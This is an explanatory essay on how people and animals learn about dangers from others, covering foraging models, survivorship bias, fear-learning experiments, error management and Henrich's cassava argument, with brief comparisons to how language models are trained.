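# How people learn what is dangerous from others, and what this implies for AI systems

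## Why people learn about dangers from others

People learn most of what they know about poisons, predators and forbidden acts from other people. Adults who avoid death cap mushrooms were almost always warned by a parent, a neighbour or a field guide, and did not find out by eating one. Learning by watching, hearing from or interacting with others is called social learning, while learning from the results of one's own trials is called individual learning. Biologists make the same distinction for other animals. *A deepening understanding of animal culture suggests lessons for conservation* (Brakes, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) also counts learning from the things an animal makes or leaves behind as social learning. Applied to people, this definition includes learning from written warnings as well as spoken ones.

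A demonstrator is the person, animal or system that a learner copies. Cultural transmission is the passing of beliefs and practices between people and generations by social learning. People learn in this way from their parents, from older people outside the family and from others their own age. Much of what they learn is how to behave. A norm is a standard of behaviour that a group shares and enforces, and a sanction is any response by others that penalises a breach, from a frown to exclusion. A taboo is a culturally transmitted prohibition that people believe brings social or supernatural penalties when broken. A child can learn "we don't eat that" years before learning what the food does to the body, and may never learn what it does.

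### When copying pays

The costly information hypothesis holds that copying others is advantageous when learning for oneself is difficult or dangerous. In *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016) credit the idea to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the mathematical theory of cultural evolution.

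Suppose a forager finds 20 unknown plants in a forest. Four are poisonous, and each of those four kills a taster one time in ten. A forager who tastes all 20 once survives with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If an elder offers a list of plants to avoid that includes three of the poisonous plants but misses the fourth, a forager who avoids the listed plants and tastes the rest once survives with probability 90 per cent.

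The real gap is wider, because a lone taster who survives has eaten every plant once without harm, and so has learned nothing about which four are poisonous. (This assumes the poison either kills or does nothing. Survivors would learn much more if it made them sick.) *Fishy culture in a changing world*, a review of learning in fish, gives the usual account of the trade-off, in which first-hand information is slow and dangerous to gather but sure to be accurate. But one person's first-hand information isn't even accurate when a hazard strikes only one time in ten. Compiling the elder's list takes many tasters and someone who remembers what happened to them, because the risk would be too great for one person.

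Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, put the trade-off into a formula. In their mathematical model an individual learner acquires some useful skill with probability p, at cost I. A social learner first looks at n members of the previous generation. If any of them has the skill, the social learner acquires it at cost S, and otherwise falls back on trying alone. The skill is worth B. Between generations the environment changes with probability e, which makes the old skill useless, and the capacity to copy has a fixed cost K. Copying spreads, and individual learners cannot displace it, when

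(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) × (1 − e) × [B(1 − p) + I − S] > K

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the n has the skill, and the second is the chance that the skill still works. The bracket holds the gain from copying, which is a better chance of ending up with the skill plus the saving in cost. With the illustrative values p = 0.5, n = 3, e = 0.1, B = 1, S = 0.1 and I = 0.4, the left side is 0.63. If danger raises the cost of individual learning from 0.4 to 2, the left side rises to 1.89, so copying is worth having at up to three times the fixed cost. In Boyd and Richerson's earlier models of what a learner does after copying, selection similarly favours leaving a copied behaviour unmodified when individual learning is costly or prone to error, provided the environment varies, but not too much.

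Copying can be easier than learning alone and still not benefit the group. *Model 18*, a tutorial simulation by Alex Mesoudi, reproduces a result that Alan Rogers published in 1988. Individual learners find the correct behaviour half the time and lose 0.2 units of fitness by trying, so their average fitness is 1.3. Copiers avoid this loss. They soon make up about four-fifths of the population, but average fitness stays at around 1.3, because copiers do well only while others are testing the current environment. When the environment shifts, they copy behaviour that has stopped working. One solution is to let each agent do both kinds of learning. This is hard to apply to lethal dangers, because testing a copied rule against eating a plant requires eating it.

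Animal experiments mostly support the hypothesis, though a recent one fits it less well. Vila-Pouca, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, cite work on European minnows, which rely more on other fish when a dummy predator is near, even if they already have reliable information. The team therefore expected that breeding guppies for survival among predators would produce fish that copied others more. For three generations, they exposed guppies to a predatory fish until about 19 per cent were left, and bred from those. They then showed 50 females, descended either from these survivors or from control lines, a video of a fish taking food from under a coloured disc, sometimes the right colour for the observer and sometimes the wrong one. Thirty-eight of the 50 learned the task. Among these, control fish whose demonstrator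 chose the wrong colour needed 1.8 times as many trials as control fish whose demonstrator chose the right one. In the predator-selected fish, the demonstrator's choice made no detectable difference.

The task carried no danger, so these fish had little to gain from copying, and each group had only 11 to 13 members. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis, which is about what animals do when trying something themselves is risky. It seems to be stronger evidence against the looser idea that animals copy more if their ancestors lived with more danger.

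### Why danger leaves so little room for error

Trial and error is a riskier way to learn about predators than about food. A young rabbit that misjudges a fox may not survive to try again, whereas a young fox that misses a rabbit goes hungry and can hunt again. *Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) simulates both kinds of learning. Each experience moves the learner's estimate of a thing's value one-tenth of the way towards the outcome. At that rate, seven trials close about half the gap between the first guess and the truth, and 22 trials close nine-tenths of it. That is fast enough for learning that a fruit is sweet, but far too slow for learning that foxes are dangerous.

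The social route in their account does without the attack. The young animal has an inborn dislike of warning calls. It hears a call when a predator appears, and the sight of the predator takes on the bad value of the call. From then on, ignoring the predator has a bad value too. (People and animals also learn some dangers unusually fast, which the next section takes up.)

Errors on the side of caution do less harm each time, but they last. *Predator or provider?*, a study of how wild animals respond to people, points out that an animal that always flees from humans never learns that some are harmless, unless it watches others feed near humans unhurt. If the elder's list had wrongly included a good plant, people following the list would have kept avoiding that plant for the same reason.

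Lindström and colleagues tested the value of social learning in a simulation where some choices could kill. A hundred agents chose repeatedly among ten options, up to seven of which were fatal half the time. Social learning generally came to dominate the population, especially when rewards kept changing. But the simulation gave observers an advantage that real ones often lack. They saw the death of any agent they were watching, and it entered their estimates as a reward of minus 1,000.

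### Evidence from survivors

Outside a simulation, people usually cannot observe those who have died from a danger. Suppose a mushroom kills 30 of the 100 people who eat it. A newcomer who arrives afterwards can meet only the 70 survivors, all of them healthy. If the mushroom were harmless, she could meet 100 healthy eaters. Unless she knows how many people ate it, she cannot tell these two cases apart by observation, and she will learn that the mushroom is dangerous only if someone tells her about the deaths.

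Statisticians call the resulting mistake survivorship bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines it as focusing on those who passed a selection process while overlooking those who did not, and credits the first description to Abraham Wald's study of damaged aircraft in the Second World War. Wald could examine only the planes that came back. Their holes showed where a plane could be hit and still fly home, so the places to worry about were those with few holes.

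When failures go unseen, a risk can even look like an advantage. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, by Jerker Denrell, explains that a risky business practice with no relation to performance among all firms can seem to improve performance among the survivors, which are mostly the firms that observers see. The same can happen among foragers. Suppose a cautious method brings everyone 10 baskets a season, while a bold one brings half its users 20 baskets and the other half nothing, and those with nothing starve. Both methods average 10 baskets, but the surviving bold foragers have twice as much as the cautious ones, so a newcomer who copies the most successful foragers will choose the bold method.

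Norway rats learn from survivors in an odd way. They come to like a food they smell on another rat's breath, even when that rat is ill from eating it. Galef, McQuoid and Whiskin, in *Further evidence that Norway rats do not socially transmit learned aversions*, found that rats with an aversion to a food lost a substantial part of it after meeting poisoned rats that had eaten that food. Noble, Todd and Tuci (2001), in *Explaining Social Learning of Food Preferences without Aversions*, asked how such a habit could evolve. They simulated up to 500 rats in 25 nests, made a tenth of the food types toxic, and varied the chance that a toxic meal kills.

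The simulated rats evolved to taste new food for themselves when poison rarely killed. When a toxic meal killed about 40 per cent of the time, they smelled their nest-mates' breath and distinguished the sick from the healthy, so they learned both what to eat and what to avoid. Above about 55 per cent, they still smelled other rats' breath but no longer distinguished sick rats from healthy ones, and copied the diet of any rat they met. The main reason was a shortage of sick rats. About 13 rats in every 1,000 came back from foraging ill when toxins never killed, compared with 3.3 at 40 per cent lethality and none when every toxic meal killed. When the researchers kept the number of sick rats at 3.3 per 1,000 or more, the rats continued to distinguish sick from healthy even at the highest lethality. Without this intervention, the average rat knew of fewer bad foods as the poisons grew deadlier.

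Copying sick and healthy rats alike can work in deadly environments. The simulated rats there hardly ever tried anything new, so a newborn could safely copy its elders' tastes and leave everything else alone. It didn't need to learn which foods were poisonous as long as the familiar foods lasted. The explanation also depends on fatally poisoned rats dying before they get back to the nest. When Noble and colleagues let them return before dying, the simulated rats distinguished sick rats from healthy ones at every high level of lethality. It is unknown whether natural toxins kill wild rats fast enough to prevent their return.

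Living animals that know about a danger can be just as uninformative. The planigale, a small Australian mammal, can learn to avoid toxic cane toads after an unpleasant taste of one, but there is no evidence that planigales learn this from each other. *Harnessing learning biases is essential for applying social learning in conservation* suggests that this is because experienced planigales keep away from toads, so the others have nothing to watch.

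A learner who knows how the gaps in the evidence arose can draw better conclusions from it. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, proves this for idealised reasoners who see some kinds of past decision more often than others. If they know how likely each kind is to be visible, they can give more weight to the kinds they rarely see. If they also know who is missing, they can use that as evidence of what those people decided. A newcomer who had a list of the village's 100 residents, and knew that everyone who had left the mushroom alone was still there, could infer that the missing 30 had eaten it.

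However, Zhao also proves that arbitrarily small errors about the selection can make learning fail, because a reasoner may take a missing record as proof of a choice that the absent person never made. With a lethal mushroom, the newcomer also needs to know the chance that an eater is still around to meet before she can make the correction, and that chance is what she is trying to find out. She can learn of the danger much more easily if the widow of someone who ate the mushroom tells her.

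### How a language model is trained

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and that its developers then train further to behave as they want. In the first stage, the model receives human writing and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece more probable. From an enormous amount of text, the model learns facts, common ways of arguing, and many warnings.

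Developers then train the model to produce answers like examples written by people or other AI systems. This is imitation learning, the training of an AI system to reproduce recorded behaviour. They also use feedback. People or automated graders score the model's own answers, and the algorithm makes the kinds that score well more likely. Many developers also write principles, which they may train the model on, use to generate examples, or give to the graders as a standard. Any of these steps can instil a safety constraint, a limit on what an AI system may do that is meant to prevent harm. One example is refusing to help make a nerve agent.

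Most of this fits the definition of social learning, but the comparison with people fails in places. The feedback stage looks like individual learning, since the model tries things and gets results, but the result is a grader's verdict, which is closer to a sanction than to a natural consequence such as a stomach ache. The costly information hypothesis also doesn't directly apply to models. A forager copies others because a trial could be fatal. A bad answer doesn't hurt the model but can injure someone else, so it is developers and the public who have reason to avoid dangerous trials.

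The problem of learning only from survivors partly applies to AI systems. Human writing includes accident reports and obituaries, so a model trained on text has some information about people who died. A collection of only good answers is more like the 70 healthy eaters, because it contains many examples of acceptable conduct but may contain no trace of the harm that the conduct avoids. The forager with the elder's list was in a similar position, with three plants to avoid, no reasons, and no hint of the fourth. The question for both people and AI systems is what they learn, and what they miss, when they learn prohibitions from examples.

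## How people and animals learn and remember what is dangerous

A child who is told an unfamiliar animal's name, what it eats and that its bite can kill may remember only that its bite can kill. This would be an example of a content bias, a tendency to attend to, remember or pass on some kinds of information more than others. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) distinguishes content biases from biases that depend on whom people learn from or on the circumstances. There is decent evidence that people have a content bias for information about danger, though the evidence is clearer for young children than for adults, and clearer for information about animals than about foods.

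Part of the bias may come from prepared learning, an inborn readiness to learn some associations more easily than others. Russell (2022), in *Error Management in Learning and Generalisation*, gives the classic example, a 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling. Their rats ate from a tube they already associated with lights and sounds. Rats that then received an electric shock connected it only with the lights and sounds, while rats that became nauseous connected the nausea only with the tube. These rats learned from their own experience, but experiments on monkeys found a similar selectivity in learning from others.

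### Monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers

Most rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory do not fear snakes. In the 1980s Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues found that such monkeys developed an intense fear of snakes after several sessions of watching a wild-reared monkey panic near one. The experiments did not show whether the monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey.

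For *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) filmed two demonstrator monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one. They then edited the tapes so that the same frightened monkey appeared to be reacting either to a smaller toy snake or to artificial flowers. This kept the demonstrator's fear the same in both versions, which mattered because in earlier experiments observers had acquired more fear when the demonstrator showed more.

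Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one of the two versions in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. To measure fear, the researchers put food behind an object and timed how long each monkey took to reach over it. They also counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. Before the videos, both groups reached quickly over all the objects. Afterwards, the monkeys whose videos showed fear of snakes hesitated at toy snakes and showed more distress near them, while those whose videos showed fear of flowers still reached readily over the flowers.

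A second experiment, with 20 other monkeys, replaced the snake and flowers with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. The monkeys learned to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit. When flowers signaled food, monkeys learned about as fast as they did with toy snakes, so flowers weren't simply hard to learn about. In an earlier version of the study, 13 monkeys saw a demonstrator panic at flowers and stay calm near snakes. Few showed signs of fearing flowers, and two came to fear snakes.

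Laboratory monkeys allowed a cleaner test than people could, because nearly everyone has heard bad things about snakes before being tested. However, both things the monkeys learned to fear were reptiles, so the experiments can't distinguish a readiness to fear dangerous animals in general from a readiness to fear reptiles.

Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, attribute such results to an evolved fear module, a brain system centred on the amygdala that responds automatically, and with little conscious control, to things that threatened our ancestors. The human evidence is harder to interpret. When experimenters pair pictures with shocks, people's skin responses fade more slowly for snakes than for flowers. But Cook and Mineka point out that some replications failed, and that a skin response may show attention rather than fear.

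Birds vary in how selective they are about what they learn to fear. Preparedness makes some fears easier to learn but does not rule out others. *Social learning and culture in birds* (Aplin, Crates and colleagues, 2025) describes reed warblers that began to mob cuckoos after seeing a neighbour do so, but did not respond after seeing a neighbour mob a harmless parrot. Blackbirds learned to fear an unfamiliar bird more easily than a plastic bottle, but they could learn to fear the bottle too. After researchers wearing distinctive masks trapped American crows, other crows learned to mob people in those masks, and the mobbing persisted for at least five years.

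### Learning an arbitrary danger by watching

People can also learn from others to avoid something that no ancestor had reason to fear. In *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* (Mueller, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), 89 people watched a video of a demonstrator who saw two signals of different colours. Something unpleasant happened to the demonstrator after only one of them. Nothing unpleasant happened to the observers, but they rated that signal as more frightening and uncomfortable than the other.

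The next day, after a reminder, the same people played a computer game in which they crossed a grid to reach a goal. They could go through a door with the threatening signal or take one extra step to use a door with the safe signal. In the first of 20 rounds, 46 people used only the safe door, 28 used only the threatening door and 14 tried both. Thirteen people did not use the threatening door in any round, and six never avoided it. Those who had found the threatening signal more uncomfortable avoided it more often. People were less inclined to avoid it when the whole route was long.

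The effect looks modest, given that avoiding the threat took only one extra step. No group played the game without seeing the video, so it is hard to say how many people would have taken the longer route anyway. The 13 people who always avoided the threatening door had no way to find out that it was harmless, much like a wild animal that flees from every human.

### What children remember

Bang Science's *Fear and Learning in Los Angeles* (2012) describes how Clark Barrett and James Broesch looked for a danger bias in the memories of children in Los Angeles and children of the Shuar, an Indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. They showed the children 16 photographs of animals such as Tasmanian devils and Komodo dragons. The animals included dangerous and safe species, and both meat-eaters and plant-eaters. In both places, children remembered whether an animal was dangerous better than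 they remembered its name or diet.

Russell treats the agreement between such different places as good evidence that the bias develops reliably in children, whatever their surroundings. Personal encounters can't easily explain it, since few children in Los Angeles have encountered a Komodo dragon. But the bias could still be partly learned. Adults in both places may stress danger when they talk about animals, and a four-year-old has had time to notice what adults care about.

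Barrett, Peterson and Frankenhuis (2016), in *Mapping the Cultural Learnability Landscape of Danger*, extended the test to artefacts and foods. They tested American city children aged four to five and Shuar children aged four to nine. In both groups, the advantage for danger information was strongest for animals and weakest for artefacts, with some differences between the cultures. This suggests that what children remember depends on the kind of object as well as on whether it could hurt them. Foods came in between, so the bias may help less with poisons than with predators.

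The bias may not last into adulthood. Broesch and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Content Biases in Learning about Animals across the Life Course*, tested older children and adults in Fiji. Older children still remembered danger and toxicity better than other facts, but the advantage shrank with age and was absent in adults. This may be because adults remember names and diets better than children do, not because they forget dangers.

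### What adults notice, remember and pass on

Other research does find a danger bias in adults, depending on the task. Stubbersfield's review separates taking information in, remembering it, and choosing to pass it on. People generally notice threatening pictures quickly, and fearful people notice them even faster. People also believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits, especially if they already think the world is dangerous, and they judge a source that mentions a threat to be more competent. These tendencies may increase belief in false warnings as much as in true ones.

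In the best-known memory experiments, James Nairne and colleagues asked people to rate how useful each word on a list would be for surviving in a foreign grassland, and then to recall the words. People recalled more words after this task than after others known to help memory, such as rating how pleasant the words were. But another team found no such advantage when the imagined scenario was more modern. Researchers have also used transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it from memory to the next, and so on. People pass on information about threats fairly well in these chains, though they pass on gossip-like information about people's relationships better.

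The evidence on sharing is the least consistent. In an experiment by Blaine and Boyer (2018), which Stubbersfield describes, people chose which items to pass on without having to remember them. They chose threats more often than positive, neutral or other negative items. In another experiment, people preferred to share positive stories with strangers and preferred to share negative ones only with friends. Someone who remembers that a mushroom is deadly may therefore still not mention it to a newcomer.

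### When it pays to avoid harmless things

Error management theory suggests why a learner might lean towards caution. Martie Haselton, David Buss and Daniel Nettle developed it to explain biases that make mistakes more frequent but less harmful. The usual example is a smoke detector. Most people would rather put up with some false alarms over burnt toast than have a detector that misses a fire.

Suppose a forager finds an unknown berry and thinks it is poisonous with probability p. Avoiding a harmless berry forgoes a benefit B, and eating a poisonous one causes a loss L. The expected loss from eating is p × L, and the expected benefit is (1 − p) × B. Avoiding the berry is better when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to

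p > B / (B + L)

If a safe berry is worth 10 units of food and poisoning does as much harm as losing 1,000 units, a forager should avoid any berry with more than a 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent, chance of being poisonous. If she finds 1,000 kinds of berry, each with a 2 per cent chance of being poisonous, she should avoid them all, although about 980 are harmless. Eating one berry of each kind would, on average, gain her 9,800 units from the harmless ones and lose her 20,000 from the poisonous ones.

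The threshold depends on need as well as danger. If the forager is starving and a meal is worth 200 units, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent, and she should eat berries she would be right to refuse when well fed. Developers face a similar trade-off when they make a language model refuse risky requests, since a low threshold produces needless refusals.

The formula applies to actions, not to beliefs or memories. The forager can know that a berry is 98 per cent likely to be harmless and still leave it alone. So error management doesn't by itself predict that people will remember dangers better. Cautious behaviour can come from a biased memory or from guessing cautiously when memory fails.

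Russell's experiments on food fit the second possibility better. In one, which Russell ran with Camille Rioux and Annie Wertz, adults learned that a food was toxic or edible and then judged similar foods. They extended toxicity to the new foods more often than chance and edibility less often, but only when they were most uncertain. Children didn't show this difference. In another experiment, adults didn't recall toxicity more accurately than other information, but when they made mistakes about it, they were more likely to call a safe food toxic than a toxic food safe.

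Some of Russell's other predictions failed. More anxious people weren't more cautious about food, and in some circumstances took greater risks. Russell also tried two methods of replicating an earlier finding that 18-month-olds learn more readily that a plant is edible than that an artefact is, and neither succeeded. Another study did replicate a related result in six-month-olds. At least for food, the case for an inborn learning bias is weaker than the animal experiments might suggest.

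### How inborn caution and social learning evolve together

Preparedness and social learning both spare an animal some risky trials, so one might make the other unnecessary. Lindström and colleagues examined this in the same simulation in which social learning generally came to dominate dangerous environments. They gave each agent ten inherited numbers, one for each option it could choose. The probability of choosing an option was proportional to

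e^(Q + P)

where Q is the value that the agent has learned for the option and P is its inherited preparedness. A positive P attracts the agent and a negative P repels it. If two options have the same learned value, but one has a preparedness of −3 and the other of 0, the agent chooses the first about one-twentieth as often. Enough good experience can still outweigh the inherited aversion.

Preparedness evolved even where social learning was common. It sharply reduced deaths, but agents collected fewer rewards because they kept to their inherited preferences after better options appeared. It also weakened selection for social learning, especially in environments that never changed, where agents could inherit most of the caution they needed.

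The agents could learn socially in two ways. They could watch another agent's choice and its outcome, or they could start life with their parent's learned values. With inheritance alone, parents could pass on what they knew about good options but nothing about lethal ones, because an agent that experienced a fatal outcome died before it could pass on what it had learned. Agents that used both methods could learn from seeing another agent die and pass that knowledge on to their offspring.

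This combination clearly dominated when the dangerous option changed from time to time, and preparedness then contributed little. Lindström and colleagues point to a parallel in people, who often develop phobias of snakes and spiders but seldom of cars or electrical outlets. A city child has to learn about traffic from other people. The simulation favored social learning, though, because copying carried no penalty and was free of errors. The runs with changing dangers also had only one dangerous option at a time, because the population died out when there were more.

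In the simulation, preparedness often took the form of an attraction to something safe. As the number of dangerous options rose, agents evolved stronger attraction to their favoured options, while their strongest aversions stayed about the same. When seven out of ten options can kill, an agent can survive by sticking to one good option, without a separate aversion to each of the seven.

### Rats learn what to eat more readily than what to avoid

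Rats are similarly better at learning from each other what to approach than what to avoid. They pick up a taste for a companion's food far more readily than an aversion to it. *Social Transmission of Avoidance Behavior under Situational Change* (Masuda and Aou, 2009) cites earlier experiments in which rats did not learn avoidance by watching another rat receive a shock or by meeting a poisoned one. In another experiment, however, rats did learn from a companion to avoid a candle flame.

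Masuda and Aou suspected that a rat must experience a danger itself before it can use another rat's experience of it. They gave 40 rats one electric shock in a dark compartment and left 37 others unshocked. In a later test, a rat waited in a lit compartment while its partner went into the dark one, received a shock and came back. The 16 previously shocked rats in this test then waited longer to enter the dark compartment than they had when alone, but the 12 unshocked rats did not. The partner's distress revived avoidance only in rats that had already learned it from their own shock.

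A partner could also make rats less cautious. When the dark compartment was safe, experienced rats entered it sooner with a partner than alone, and soonest with a partner that had never been shocked.

The asymmetry doesn't hold for every species. Aplin and colleagues cite experiments on blue tits and great tits suggesting that information about which foods to avoid can spread quickly through their social networks. People can teach each other much more about danger because, unlike rats, they can describe it to someone who has never seen it.

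### Stories retold by language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people pay particular attention to threats. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield first tested whether a model also favours threats when it retells material, in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023). They gave an early version of ChatGPT material from previous experiments on people and had it retell the material in chains, with each retelling based on the one before. Like people, it favoured threatening content. It also favoured negative information, social information, and information that fitted gender stereotypes.

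People and language models may retell stories in similar ways for different reasons. A person in such a chain forgets parts of the story, but a language model has the whole text available while it writes, so forgetting can't explain what it leaves out. Error management doesn't directly explain the result, because omitting a poison does the model no harm. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that content about threats is widespread in the training data, which could explain the result. A simpler possibility is that the threat is often the most important part of a story, so any competent summary would keep it. Researchers could test these explanations by using stories in which the threat is a minor detail.

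The experiment tested only one system, which is now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about current models. It also measured only what the system wrote, which doesn't show whether a language model that faithfully retells a warning would act on it. Mueller and colleagues, by contrast, checked whether people who had learned of a threat would go out of their way to avoid it.

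## Cassava and whether people must understand a safety practice

A community can pass on a precaution without anyone knowing its purpose. The best-known example is processing cassava, or manioc, a starchy root from South America that is now a staple across the tropics. Some varieties contain enough cyanide to kill, yet Indigenous peoples of the Amazon have lived on them for thousands of years. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this was possible because people trusted the inherited processing method over their own judgement. Critics reply that cooks have ordinary reasons for following it, such as wanting good bread. The evidence from Africa, where cassava still poisons people, doesn't entirely fit either account.

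### How cassava poisons people

An intact cassava root holds little free cyanide. Its cells store linamarin, a compound of sugar and bound cyanide. The enzyme that breaks linamarin down is in the cell walls, separate from it. Chewing or grating the root brings the two together. The enzyme splits linamarin into sugar and acetone cyanohydrin, which then breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011), a review of the paralytic disease of that name, describes this reaction as a defence against insects and other animals.

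A cook can use the same reaction to make the root safe. If she breaks open the cells and waits, the cyanide forms and then washes away or evaporates before anyone eats the root. This is why *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* ranks pounding and crushing as the most effective ways to remove linamarin. Boiling a bitter root whole works poorly because heat destroys the enzyme and leaves the linamarin intact. Gut bacteria can release the cyanide after the meal.

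A large dose of cyanide causes vomiting, dizziness, headache and sometimes convulsions, usually four to six hours after eating. *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour* (Alitubeera, Eyu and colleagues, 2019) describes 98 cases and two deaths in western Uganda. The first people fell ill a few hours after a funeral meal, and more fell ill after the evening meals of the next three days. The investigators traced the flour to one wholesaler and found that it contained an average of 88 parts per million (ppm) of cyanide, compared with the World Health Organization's recommended limit of 10 ppm.

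Konzo is a permanent, stiff paralysis of both legs. It sets in within days, mostly in women of childbearing age and children over three, after several weeks on a diet of little but badly processed cassava. The body normally uses sulphur from protein to turn cyanide into thiocyanate, which is less harmful and leaves in the urine. People who eat almost nothing but cassava take in the most cyanide, and they are also the least able to neutralise it because cassava supplies very little of that protein. Researchers still don't know exactly how the nerve damage happens. There were 6,788 cases in published reports up to 2009, but Nzwalo and Cliff cite an unofficial figure of 100,000 for the Democratic Republic of Congo alone in 2000.

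### What each step of the Tukanoan method does

*Why "Bitter" Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) reports that the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mainly high-cyanide cassava, although they also have low-cyanide varieties. Henrich describes how they process the roots in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), excerpted in *How should people approach traditions?* from the University of Notre Dame. Women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them into bread.

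Darna Dufour, who did most of the research on Tukanoan cassava, measured the cyanide and found that it fell at each stage of processing, until almost none was left. Amazonian methods typically remove 97 to 99 per cent. A very toxic root might start with 500 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram and end with 5 to 15.

Brazilian researchers measured total cyanide through a similar sequence for making dry flour. The roots started at 160 milligrams per kilogram and still had 149 after grinding. Pressing out the liquid brought this down to 68, and roasting brought it to 5. Grinding barely lowers the total, but the later steps depend on it because it lets the enzyme reach the linamarin. In the Tukanoan method, the two days of waiting give the enzyme more time, and baking drives off more of the cyanide that has formed.

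### Henrich's argument

Henrich calls the steps of this method causally opaque. Causal opacity is the property of a practice whose users cannot see why its steps work. His argument has four premises:

1. A shorter method would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so the remaining steps prevent only harm that takes years to appear.
2. People can't see this connection. They rarely meet anyone with cyanide poisoning, because the method works, and they would have trouble linking a swollen neck or weak legs to a food they had eaten for years without trouble.
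3. The method is costly. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on it.
4. Tukanoans keep all the steps anyway.

He concludes that natural selection has favoured people who often trust what they inherit from earlier generations over their own intuition and experience. To illustrate, he imagines a self-reliant Tukanoan mother who decides that the method is meant to remove bitterness. She experiments and finds a quicker way to do that, which gives her more time for her children, but years later her family begins to fall ill.

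In Henrich's account, nobody had to work out the full method. Over generations, people copied their healthier and more successful neighbours, so better ways of preparing cassava spread. This could explain how a method becomes safer than anyone knows. But the conclusion about trust follows only if the Tukanoans have no other reason to keep the late steps.

### Better bread as a reason to wait

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggest that Tukanoans do have another reason to follow the steps. The early, laborious steps remove most of the cyanide, which makes the cassava less bitter and stops it from making people violently sick, so anyone who skipped them would soon notice. Mercier and Morin wrote to Dufour about the late steps. Dufour replied that the delay before baking gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a more breadlike texture. Tukanoans prefer it that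 way, and often comment on how well a particular woman makes bread.

Dufour also described the late steps as "costly in time, but not effort". During these steps, the starch and fibre are left to stand. Most of the quarter of a day that Henrich says people give up by trusting tradition therefore goes on steps with an obvious benefit, and a cook doesn't need much trust in tradition to wait two days for better bread.

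Mercier and Morin concede that the taste may be acquired. Tukanoans might have let the cassava sit because everyone else did, and then come to like the result. The original cause would then be conformist bias, the tendency to copy the majority more than in proportion to its size, which a later section examines. Mercier and Morin propose giving people from various cultures bread made with and without the delay, to see whether most prefer the bread made with it.

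The test would be worth running, but it would settle less than it seems to. If people everywhere preferred the sourdough version, this would show that people can appreciate a benefit of the delay without the tradition. If only Tukanoans preferred it, the preference would probably be learned, but it could still keep the practice going today. A woman whose family complains about flat, bland bread has a reason to wait even if the family learned its tastes. A more informative test would be to offer Tukanoan bakers a quick way to get the same taste and texture, and see whether they still left the cassava to sit.

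The claim that a shorter method would seem safe is also doubtful. Henrich writes that boiling bitter cassava prevents the acute symptoms, but it leaves much of the linamarin in place. If the self-reliant mother only boiled her roots, her family might be vomiting by evening. She could more plausibly skip just the two-day wait without anyone noticing, since most of the cyanide has gone by that stage.

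It is also unclear how much protection the wait provides. Nobody has recorded konzo in South America, but processed cassava there still contains some cyanide, and many African methods remove about as much. Eating fish may explain part of the difference between the regions. Fish is the main source of protein for many Amazonian peoples, and it supplies the sulphur that neutralises cyanide and the iodine that helps prevent goitre. The self-reliant mother's children might have been fine if they ate enough fish.

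The method may have begun as a way to preserve cassava, since fresh roots spoil within days while flour and bread keep. According to one hypothesis, people first grated and drained low-cyanide roots. Because this also removed cyanide, they would have later been able to stop avoiding toxic plants and favour the bitter varieties that pests left alone. The hypothesis remains untested because evidence on which varieties came first is still missing.

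*Reason isn't magic* (Hoffman, 2019) presents cassava as a story people tell about the limits of reason. In the comments, Hoffman (as Benquo) objects to treating reason and accumulated knowledge as opposites, since science also depends on knowledge built up over time. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, argues that traditional methods come from people who tinker, watch the results and keep what works. On this view, a cook today may not know why a step matters, although someone long ago did.

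This is a fair objection to the idea that nobody ever understood the method, but there is no record of the tinkering either. The objection also doesn't contradict Henrich's broader view that people owe their success more to accumulated culture than to individual intelligence. A person can hold that view and still think that the Tukanoans wait for the bread to taste right. Clarke and Heyes (2017) are sympathetic to Henrich's view in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, their review of his book.

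### What people know where cassava causes konzo

For *Farmers' perceptions on the causes of cassava root bitterness*, Imakumbili, Semu and colleagues (2019) interviewed 120 farmers in konzo-affected villages in Tanzania. The farmers knew that some of the varieties they planted were very bitter and toxic, so the danger may be easier to see than Henrich suggests. About 93 per cent grew bitter varieties anyway, because these deter pests and thieves, keep longer in the ground and make better flour for the local porridge. They often grew sweet varieties too, close to home where they could guard them.

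The farmers' knowledge had gaps. All 120 said that bitterness depends on the variety, but only 17 mentioned the soil and five mentioned the season, although cyanide levels can rise nine- or tenfold in the dry season. The interviewers asked an open question about bitterness and did not ask about illness, so the farmers may have known more than they said. But a konzo prevention programme had visited the same villages a few years earlier, so some of what they knew may have come from health workers.

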